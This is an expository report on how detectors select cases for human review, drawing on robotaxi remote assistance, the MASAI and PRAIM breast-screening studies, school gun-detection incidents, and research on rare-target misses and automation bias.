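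In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) found no significant difference between choosing factory inspection images for review at random and choosing them by uncertainty. Their detector stores features of normal products and flags anything too far from them. When a reviewer rejects a false alarm, the system adds features of that image to its store. When the detector started with ten normal images per product, these corrections closed a median of 66% of the gap between it and a detector built from the full training set. Nearly all of the gain came from correcting false alarms, and correcting missed defects had almost no effect.

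The review order made no difference partly because the simulated reviewers worked through nearly all of the detector's errors either way. They also saw only images that the detector had got wrong, which real reviewers couldn't pick out in advance. The result from Abbas and colleagues therefore doesn't show that ranking is unimportant for a team that can check only 2% of its material.

### Searching fleet recordings for rare objects

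Test cars record far more video than people can watch. Shoeb, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Have We Ever Encountered This Before?*, imagine a driverless car that has hit a dog. Investigators want to see every earlier encounter with a dog, but the car's known classes don't include dogs, so no label exists to search for. The proposed method finds such recordings in several steps:

1. The anomaly detector RbA marks unfamiliar regions in each frame.
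2. A small model removes probable false alarms, judging by each region's size, shape, position and uncertainty.
3. The method keeps only regions on the road, after filling gaps in the detected road surface where an obstacle might be.
4. A tracker links regions that overlap from frame to frame and discards any object seen in fewer than ten frames.
5. CLIP, the model that compares images with text, converts a cut-out of each object into a list of numbers.
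6. An investigator types "dog", and the system returns the recordings whose best-matching cut-out is close enough to that word.

The first four steps don't depend on the query, so a company can run them once and store only the recordings that contain a detected object. This also reduces how much video the cars have to transmit. Searching the cut-outs worked much better than searching whole frames, because an obstacle usually fills only a small part of the picture. Tracking also helped, because one close view of an object can be enough to find a recording in which most views are distant.

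Shoeb and colleagues tested the search on two sets of real videos, SOS and WOS, and a computer-generated set, CWL. The table shows the average precision of the search results.

| Version of the method | SOS | WOS | CWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 52% | 59% | 37% |
| Older anomaly detector (maximized entropy) | 38% | 26% | 26% |
| No model to remove false alarms | 24% | 33% | 36% |
| True road boundary supplied | 65% | 65% | 41% |

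False alarms caused serious problems even though a person would review the results, because they confused the tracker and left the reviewer with many irrelevant objects. Many came from the pavement, where unfamiliar things are common, and supplying the true road boundary removed these.

A detector's pixel score was a poor guide to its usefulness as a filter. On WOS, the older detector had a slightly higher pixel average precision than RbA (95% vs. 94%), but its object-level F1 was lower (30% vs. 49%) and its search results were less than half as good. For a search, finding whole objects without many stray regions is more useful than marking every pixel.

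The search can't return an object that the anomaly detector missed. The text comparison adds more misses, as reviewers did in the clip example. So does the ten-frame rule, which at 10 frames a second removes anything the method tracks for less than a second. An earlier approach groups cut-outs by appearance instead of matching them to text, but Shoeb and colleagues note that it can put objects of the same kind into separate groups, and that searching requires an example picture or hand-made labels.

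The test sets contain only 90 videos, made to show obstacles. Obstacles would be far rarer in ordinary fleet recordings, so false alarms would make up much more of the results. The experiments support the order of the steps, but they don't show how many hours of work the search would save a company.

Recordings found this way can supply training images and the labelled hazards that conformal risk control needs. But a set built only from flagged objects can't be used to measure the same detector's miss rate, because it leaves out everything the detector missed. A company that set its threshold on such a set would underestimate how often the detector misses hazards.

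### Live requests from driverless cars

A driverless car also selects cases for people to check when it sends a request to remote staff. A typical case is an unusual road closure or a blocked pick-up area. The worker looks at the car's sensor data, then approves a plan the car proposed or suggests another path. The car's own system normally keeps driving and can reject the suggestion.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, which is about 24,000 miles an hour. If each request took a worker 30 seconds (an invented figure), 70 people could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one request for every three miles driven. The staffing figures therefore put only a loose limit on how often the cars need help.

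Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies it asked refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Waymo treats this figure as a trade secret. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars may send remote staff a request even when they can confidently proceed, and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a worker answers. A count of requests would therefore exaggerate how much the cars rely on people. The share of requests in which a worker changed the car's plan would be more informative, and Markey had also asked for that.

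Motional says unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6%, which it attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. The number of obstacle requests probably fell a lot, but the size of the drop depends on how the number of other requests changed. If that number stayed the same, obstacle requests fell by more than 99%. If it grew tenfold as the service expanded, they fell by 93%.

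### Why remote review suits a stopped car

Waymo says the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds". If that means five seconds, a car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) covers 100 metres before the advice arrives and then needs another 29 metres to stop, so it would have to detect an obstacle 129 metres ahead. At that distance, an object half a metre wide would be only about 8 pixels across in the example camera from earlier.

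When the obstacle is 35 metres ahead, the car has about 0.3 seconds before it must brake. Waymo's median one-way delay is 0.15 seconds to its US centres and 0.25 seconds to those abroad, so the round trip takes 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, even before anyone looks at the picture. A faster connection wouldn't help much, because most of the total delay is the time people take to understand the scene and respond.

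The three-way rule gives the same result. If the car keeps driving while it waits, an answer that arrives too late to prevent a collision has the same effect as a reviewer's miss. With the example costs, asking the reviewer is never worthwhile if they miss 90% or more of real hazards. When a collision is imminent, nearly every answer would come too late, however skilled the reviewer, so the car has to decide for itself. Waymo says its requests aren't designed for real-time collision avoidance.

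Once a car has stopped safely, waiting for an answer delays the trip, and the worker has to decide only whether and how the car should continue. Motional says that its remote interactions typically take place when the car is stationary or moving very slowly. Tesla allows its staff to drive a car remotely as a last resort, but they can take control only at 2 mph or less and can't exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, requires them to remain safe even if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

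Remote staff can't make up for a hazard that the car doesn't detect. Waymo's workers don't watch vehicles continuously, so if a car classifies a tyre as road and sends no request, no worker sees the tyre. Remote assistance therefore mostly helps with false alarms and uncertainty, for example by getting a car moving again after it has stopped for a harmless object.

The workers can also make mistakes. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies say their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but this one followed it. One incident isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but it suggests a weakness in relying on the car's software to reject bad advice, since the car requests help in situations that the software may not interpret well.

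### When many cars need help at once

One event can cause many cars to ask for human help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across the city. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars treat dark lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights on the Saturday of the power cut. The spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion.

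For example, ten workers who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 20 requests a minute, so they easily keep up with 15. If requests rise to 45 a minute for an hour, 1,500 will be waiting at the end of it, and the newest will take 75 minutes to reach a worker. Average demand is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many workers to have on duty.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately, because the first request in the queue may come from a car that can't move until a worker has helped the one in front.

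Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can call in more people, transfer requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the fleet helps when demand rises gradually, but in a sudden power cut the cars are already on the road. An operator could also shorten the wait by letting cars proceed without confirmation when the queue is long, but some cars would then drive on when a worker would have stopped them.

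## What happened where detectors sort cases for human readers

Robotaxi companies keep most of their figures on human review private, but breast screening programmes publish theirs. Radiologists in these programmes find a cancer in about six of every thousand women, and follow-up reveals many of the cancers they missed. The evidence from schools that use cameras to detect guns is much weaker. Two incidents at these schools show what can go wrong before an alert reaches a reviewer and after the reviewer has handled it.

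### One radiologist or two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether a detector could decide which examinations need the second reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to detector-guided reading or standard double reading.

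The detector, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The scale was meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score, but only 7.2% scored 10 in the trial. Radiologists could see the score while reading. On examinations that scored 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, and radiologists were instructed to turn these marks on only after reading the images without them. They could then clear the woman, recall her for further tests, or refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

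| | With the detector | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with the detector found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They recalled 83 more women in total and 76 more women with cancer, so false alarms hardly increased. They also did 44% less reading, about 1.15 readings per woman instead of 2.07. The detector and radiologists together therefore reached a better operating point than standard double reading.

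The trial can't show which part of the method helped. Removing second readings wouldn't by itself find more cancers, so the gain presumably came from the scores and marks. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists more alert where cancer was common and less inclined to recall women where it was rare.

Radiologists still overruled the detector often. The software labelled 655 examinations "extra-high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% and cleared about 400. Radiologists also made 169 recalls because of symptoms that women reported, information that a detector scoring only the images would not have.

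The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that among the first 80,033 women, 6.1 cancers per thousand were found with the detector and 5.1 under standard reading, a difference of about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists became better at using the detector. But the rate under standard reading also fell slightly by the end, so some of the growth may be due to chance.

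### The cancers that screening missed

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. It used this measure because finding more cancers doesn't prove that a method misses fewer dangerous ones. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the group screened with the detector and 93 in the other group after two years of follow-up. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women.

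That is 12% fewer, but a difference of 11 between counts of this size often arises by chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, describes the reduction as not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% higher with the detector, and it did. The result is therefore stronger evidence for reducing the number of readings than for claiming that fewer women will have a missed cancer. Encouragingly, though, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact in Reducing* (Hall, 2026) reports 43 invasive interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes with the detector and 59 without.

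Hall also reports that sensitivity (recall) rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. These sensitivities match the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

with the detector: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without it: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. The other 65 or so may include cancers that would have surfaced later and some that would never have caused harm. Chance may also explain part of the difference. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Finding a slow-growing cancer earlier raises the measured sensitivity even if it doesn't help the patient.

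Measured sensitivity also depends on the length of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Sensitivity was 43.7% for the first radiologist and 54.1% for the system. A single reader will miss more cancers than two readers would, but the longer follow-up presumably also counted cancers that were too small to see at the original screening.

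Interval cancers also show that testing on known cases can mislead. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A developer who tested only on cancers that radiologists had already found would see an improvement and wouldn't learn that the detector was no better at finding the ones they had missed.

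### A tag before the reading and an alert after it

In the German PRAIM study, two radiologists still read every woman's mammograms, but AI software changed what they saw on their screens when they used it. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the software, Vara MG, for 260,739 of them. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

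The software tags examinations that look very unsuspicious as "normal". For the most suspicious ones, it waits for the radiologist's decision. If the radiologist finds nothing, it shows a "safety net" alert that marks the area to check again, and the radiologist can change the decision or keep it. The thresholds came from older German data and were meant to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger the alert for 1.5%. In the study, the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%.

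Radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their decision in 1,077 cases. Those changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim may be slightly too strong, because one radiologist's decision triggers the alert, and the other radiologist might have flagged the same woman. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only longer follow-up can show how many they were wrong to reject.

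Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal" in this group. These women would have received a false all-clear if nobody had read their images. But finding these cancers took 1,905 recalls, or 95 per cancer, compared with about 7 per cancer in the group as a whole. It also took roughly 168 hours of reading per cancer, calculated from the published figures for two readers averaging 39 seconds each per examination.

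Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared the tagged examinations without human review. Reading would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the group with the detector would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group. The calculation includes only cancers found at screening, so it leaves out any that both the software and the radiologists missed.

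The tag may also have affected what radiologists found. In the control group, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 examinations that the software would have tagged "normal", or 0.23 per thousand. In the detector group, they found 0.13 per thousand among examinations with that tag. They may have looked less carefully after seeing it, but they recalled slightly more of these women than radiologists in the control group did (1.2% vs. 1.1%), which doesn't fit that explanation well. The cancer counts are small and the groups weren't randomised, so chance or selection could also explain the difference.

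### When reviewers choose which cases get the detector

Radiologists in PRAIM could choose for each examination whether to use Vara's viewer, and the worklist already showed the "normal" tag. The viewer lacked some useful tools, such as a way to zoom all four images together, and sharing notes between viewers was awkward. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the group with the detector had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group.

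Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with the detector, given the radiologists involved and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without the detector, which changed the results considerably.

| Per thousand women | With the detector | Control group |
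|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before the statistical adjustment, radiologists using the detector recalled 16% more women than the control group did. After the adjustment, the result was 2.5% fewer recalls, a difference small enough to be chance. The claim that the detector found more cancers without adding recalls therefore depends on the statistical model.

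The higher detection rate is better supported, because moving suspicious examinations to the other viewer would have put more cancers in the control group and made the detector look worse. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, where no effect was expected, and the difference was only 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the test couldn't rule out a moderate bias. More than half of the adjusted increase in cancers was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. MASAI provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without the detector, rather than letting radiologists choose.

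### Guns on school cameras

Omnilert's software searches video from school cameras for visible guns and sends possible sightings to people to check. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, wounded another and then killed himself. The district had installed Omnilert in its schools the previous year, but the software raised no alert about his pistol.

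The district and Omnilert gave different explanations. Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025) quotes a district spokesman as saying the shooter was too far from the cameras. According to ABC 17 News, Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. More or better-placed cameras could help in either case, but no camera can detect a gun that stays inside a bag. WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that Omnilert, which a survivor is suing, blamed the district's choice of which cameras to equip. Omnilert also said the same camera later raised alerts when police officers drew their guns. Those alerts show that the software was running, but not that it could have detected the pistol from where the shooter stood.

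Human review couldn't help at Antioch because the reviewers received no alert to check. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025) says that a human must verify every alert from weapon detection systems because none is completely accurate. That requirement can reduce false alarms but not missed weapons.

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The reviewers judged the alert correctly, but armed police still confronted him. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

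| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school-safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

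Police drew their guns, handcuffed Allen and searched him. The principal hadn't noticed that the alert had been cancelled. According to Maryland's inspector general for education, whose findings The Baltimore Banner reported, the principal had opened a link in a text message and enlarged the image, which could cause someone to miss the second message cancelling the alert. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Most were supposed to treat it as information only, but nothing stopped one of them from acting on it 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it.

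The image was apparently hard to judge. Omnilert's monitoring team had also looked at it, and a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object closely resembled a gun. Allen said the picture police showed him looked like a bag of crisps. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of his hand as well as the bag.

Since 2023, the county has received thousands of alerts, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The alert rate per camera is still low. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, so even 9,500 alerts would average only one per camera over about two years. But guns are so rare in schools that even this low rate makes nearly every alert false. Reviewers therefore mostly cancel alerts, and a system that sends the cancellation separately from the alert can undo their work.

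### What people could see and overrule

The breast-screening detectors changed how carefully people looked at each case, while the school system decided whether a reviewer looked at all.

| Design | Who checks cases without a flag | What people can overrule | Time for a decision | How misses come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist | High and low scores | No emergency deadline | Two years of follow-up |
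| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Alerts and "normal" tags | Median of 16 seconds for tagged cases and 99 seconds for alerts | Planned follow-up of two to three years |
| School gun detection | No assigned reviewer | Alerts only | One to two minutes at Kenwood | Someone sees, finds or fires the gun |
| Search of fleet recordings | Nobody | Flags only | No emergency deadline | Someone checks a sample of discarded clips |

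Another arrangement uses the detector to check a radiologist's decision afterwards. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study sent examinations above a set score to a meeting of radiologists, even if neither reader had selected them. The first readers didn't know the score, so it couldn't sway them, and the meeting could still reject the detector's choice. According to Eisemann and colleagues, the detector and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women.

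### What could carry over to driving

A company that reviews recorded clips could use random assignment, as MASAI did, to compare two review methods without knowing how many hazards each one misses. Suppose it randomly divides a million clips between the methods, and reviewers confirm 900 hazards with one and 750 with the other. Both halves should contain about the same number of hazards, so the first method's recall is about 1.2 times the second's. The company still wouldn't know whether either method is good enough, because the true figures could be 90% and 75%, or 45% and 37.5%.

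PRAIM's order of decisions could also work for clips. A reviewer would judge each clip first, and a second detector would raise an alert only if the reviewer had cleared a clip that the detector scored highly. PRAIM's results suggest that this can catch real misses, although the road version would need its own test. Reviewers shouldn't choose which clips to check with the detector after seeing its score, because this would distort the comparison, as it did in Germany.

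Thresholds need checking at each new site. When researchers ran Google's system at 12 British sites without letting it affect patients' care, the data had shifted and they had to recalibrate the threshold. Cameras, roads and weather change more often for cars than equipment does in screening clinics, so a company would probably have to repeat this check many times.

The screening results don't support discarding every clip that a detector passes. At least one radiologist still read each examination in MASAI, and two did in PRAIM, but nobody would watch the discarded clips in a fleet search. The results are also weak evidence about live braking, where a car may have less than a second to act.

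Flagged cases are often easier to check in driving than in medicine. A doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether a shadow is cancer, but a car often gets close enough within seconds to show whether a dark shape was a tyre or a patch of asphalt. Medicine has the advantage with unflagged cases, because a missed cancer often causes symptoms later, and a registry can link the diagnosis to the earlier mammogram. On the road, misses usually come to light only if they lead to a collision or sudden steering.

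## How people judge cases that a detector has selected

In the million-clip example, reviewers recognised a fixed 90% of the anomalies that the detector sent them. Real reviewers' recall falls when hazards are rare, and a machine's suggestion can raise or lower it. Researchers have measured both effects in radiologists and students, and the effect of rarity in airport screeners too, though mostly in experiments where mistakes harmed nobody.

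### Rare targets are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects, a rough imitation of an X-rayed bag. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Wolfe's group later used realistic X-ray images of bags, and people missed 20% of targets when half the bags held one and 46% when 2% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses when targets are rare the low-prevalence effect.

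Radiologists also missed more cancers when cancer was rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the examinations the radiologists read in that period showed cancer, and they missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers on average. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were clearly visible.

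Most of the low-prevalence effect seems to come from people raising their threshold for reporting a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with an average shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not change reliably. The average shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and over half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

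A higher threshold can be rational, since under the cost rule the threshold also rises when hazards are rarer. But raising it does harm where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

The figures from Evans and colleagues don't fit a change in threshold alone. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant to call a case abnormal, their false alarms should have fallen from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic (a rough calculation that assumes scores follow a bell-shaped distribution). They fell to 20%. Chance could explain the gap, with only 50 healthy cases, but the clinic also differed from the laboratory in ways other than prevalence.

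Some experiments found no effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, neither radiologists nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare, possibly because the task was easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every answer whether it was right, presumably because people who are repeatedly told that "no" was right come to expect another "no". They cite an experiment on road hazards in which the effect appeared only with such feedback. People who review driving clips seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory results may overstate how much they would miss. But radiologists in a clinic, who don't get it either, still missed 30% of the inserted cancers.

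### Whether a filtered queue helps

When a detector removes most harmless cases, hazards make up a larger share of the queue, which should make reviewers more willing to report them. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested this with five sets of X-rayed bags in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, weapons were scarce in every set but the fourth. Screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

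Higher recall can come with many more false alarms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 old screening examinations, half of them from women with cancer, without telling the radiologists the proportion. The table compares their decisions with those of the original radiologists.

| | Cancers recalled (of 379) | Healthy women recalled (of 379) |
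|---|---|---|
| Original screening, where cancer was rare | 232 (61%) | 6 (2%) |
| New reading, where half had cancer | 307 (81%) | 124 (33%) |

The radiologists found 75 more cancers and recalled 118 more healthy women. They also lacked the earlier images and the notes on symptoms that the original readers had, so prevalence may not explain the whole change.

If reviewers of the 20,930 flagged clips shifted by as much, they would find about 190 more anomalies but accept about 6,200 more harmless clips, or 33 for each extra anomaly. They would probably shift less, because only 4.5% of those clips contain real anomalies, not half. Most of the "low-prevalence" conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had between 2% and 5% targets, so the flagged clips would still count as low-prevalence by laboratory standards.

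The first part of the rise in prevalence may help reviewers most. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes results from Airport Scanner, a game in which players search bags for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, but if prevalence explains most of the difference, going from one anomaly in 1,000 clips to one in 22 could help reviewers a lot.

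The players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared, and some kinds can remain rare even after filtering. If one anomaly in a hundred is a fallen ladder, ladders appear in only about one of every 2,200 flagged clips, so reviewers who see plenty of lost tyres could still overlook a ladder.

### When the machine suggests the wrong answer

Automation bias can make people abandon a judgment they would have got right alone. *Augmentation or erosion*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports the clearest experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

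| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the bias but did not remove it. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how people respond to advice presented as coming from a machine, not the harm caused by any actual product.

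Al-Bazzaz and colleagues tested a real detector by having radiologists read 758 examinations without it, then again six weeks later with its scores and marks on screen. In the second reading, the radiologists recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also 23 fewer women with cancer. They missed 39 cancers that they had found in the first reading and found 16 new ones. The detector's threshold suited ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and seeing its output shifted the radiologists towards that operating point.

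Individual readers dropped a suspicion 168 times after seeing a low score, wrongly in 57 of them, and added one only six times. They dropped 39% of the findings they had rated as doubtful but only about 2% of those they had rated as more suspicious. People are therefore most likely to defer to a detector's low score in the cases where their own judgment would have been most useful. But the session with the detector always came second, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

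Reviewers can assess a case correctly and still make the wrong decision about it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, gave trainee radiologists wrong estimates of cancer risk. Their BI-RADS ratings did not get significantly worse, but their recommendations for the patient did, so a test that measured only the ratings would have missed the effect. In 19.4% of the cases that they had rated correctly, the trainees changed their recommendation to follow the AI estimate.

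Similar errors occur outside breast imaging. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted a quarter of these readings, and 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. Warnings may not be enough to prevent such errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

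When reviewers work through a queue of flagged clips, automation bias inclines them to see a hazard because the detector flagged one, while the low-prevalence effect inclines them to see none after a long run of harmless clips. If the screen also shows the detector's score, a low score could add to the latter tendency and make a reviewer dismiss a real but faint object.

### Why most alarms for rare events are false

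A reviewer's job is to look at every flag, but a driver can decide that a warning isn't worth attention. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued that drivers may have good reason to decide this, because collisions are so rare that most warnings are false even when the system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate.

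The probability that an alarm is real, called its posterior probability, is the same thing as precision. Bayes' rule gives it directly:

P(collision | alarm) = R × π / (R × π + F × (1 − π))

R is the alarm's recall, F its false-alarm rate and π the prevalence of impending collisions. Suppose that a driver comes close behind another vehicle 100 times a day, and that one of every 10,000 such encounters would end in a collision without a warning. These figures are invented. With a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probability is

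0.99 × 0.0001 / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) = 0.0098

The driver hears about one false alarm a day and one real alarm roughly every 100 days. Nearly all the alarms come from the 9,999 harmless encounters, so raising recall to 100% would barely change the share of alarms that are real, and only a lower false-alarm rate would increase it much.

| False-alarm rate | Probability that an alarm is real | False alarms for each real one |
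|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 9.0% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 1 |

Even if only about 1% of alarms are real, the alarm may still be worth having, because a needless beep does little harm. Sounding it is justified if a collision is more than 101 times as bad as a needless beep. But that calculation assumes that the driver reacts to every alarm. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts recall to 90% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, so that one alarm in 12 is real. If drivers react to 95% of the stricter system's alarms but only 60% of the more sensitive system's, they will react in 86% of impending collisions with the stricter system and 59% with the sensitive one. A designer who considers only the detector's errors when setting the threshold can therefore choose a more sensitive system that leaves drivers less safe.

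### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Human-factors researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on without checking when it stays silent. In theory, misses weaken reliance, and false alarms weaken compliance, so people respond late or not at all. Alarm fatigue is a loss of compliance after many alarms that needed no action.

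People do not always switch off a system they distrust. In a simulated flight task, pilots trusted a missile-warning sensor less and reacted to it more slowly as its false-alarm rate rose, but they still preferred to keep some automation. According to the experimental paper *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation*, people may also keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

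"Reliability" in that figure means the share of all the machine's judgments that are correct. The detector in the million-clip example judges 98% of clips correctly, yet 95% of its flags are false. A company could truthfully call it 98% reliable, but the people reviewing its flags would find that hard to believe.

False alarms also differ in whether the person who receives them can tell what caused them. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, used a driving simulator to study two kinds. One occurs at random, with no cause that the driver can identify. The other occurs when the system classifies a situation as dangerous but the driver doesn't, such as when a car ahead brakes to turn off. Both are false positives in the error table, but the driver can learn from the second kind what the system reacts to.

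People can reject a machine's advice without distrusting the machine. Radiologists in the German screening study dismissed more than half of the safety-net alerts, and many of those alerts were presumably wrong. A joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns of automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken. To tell sound judgment from aversion, one has to know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

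### Speed and tiredness

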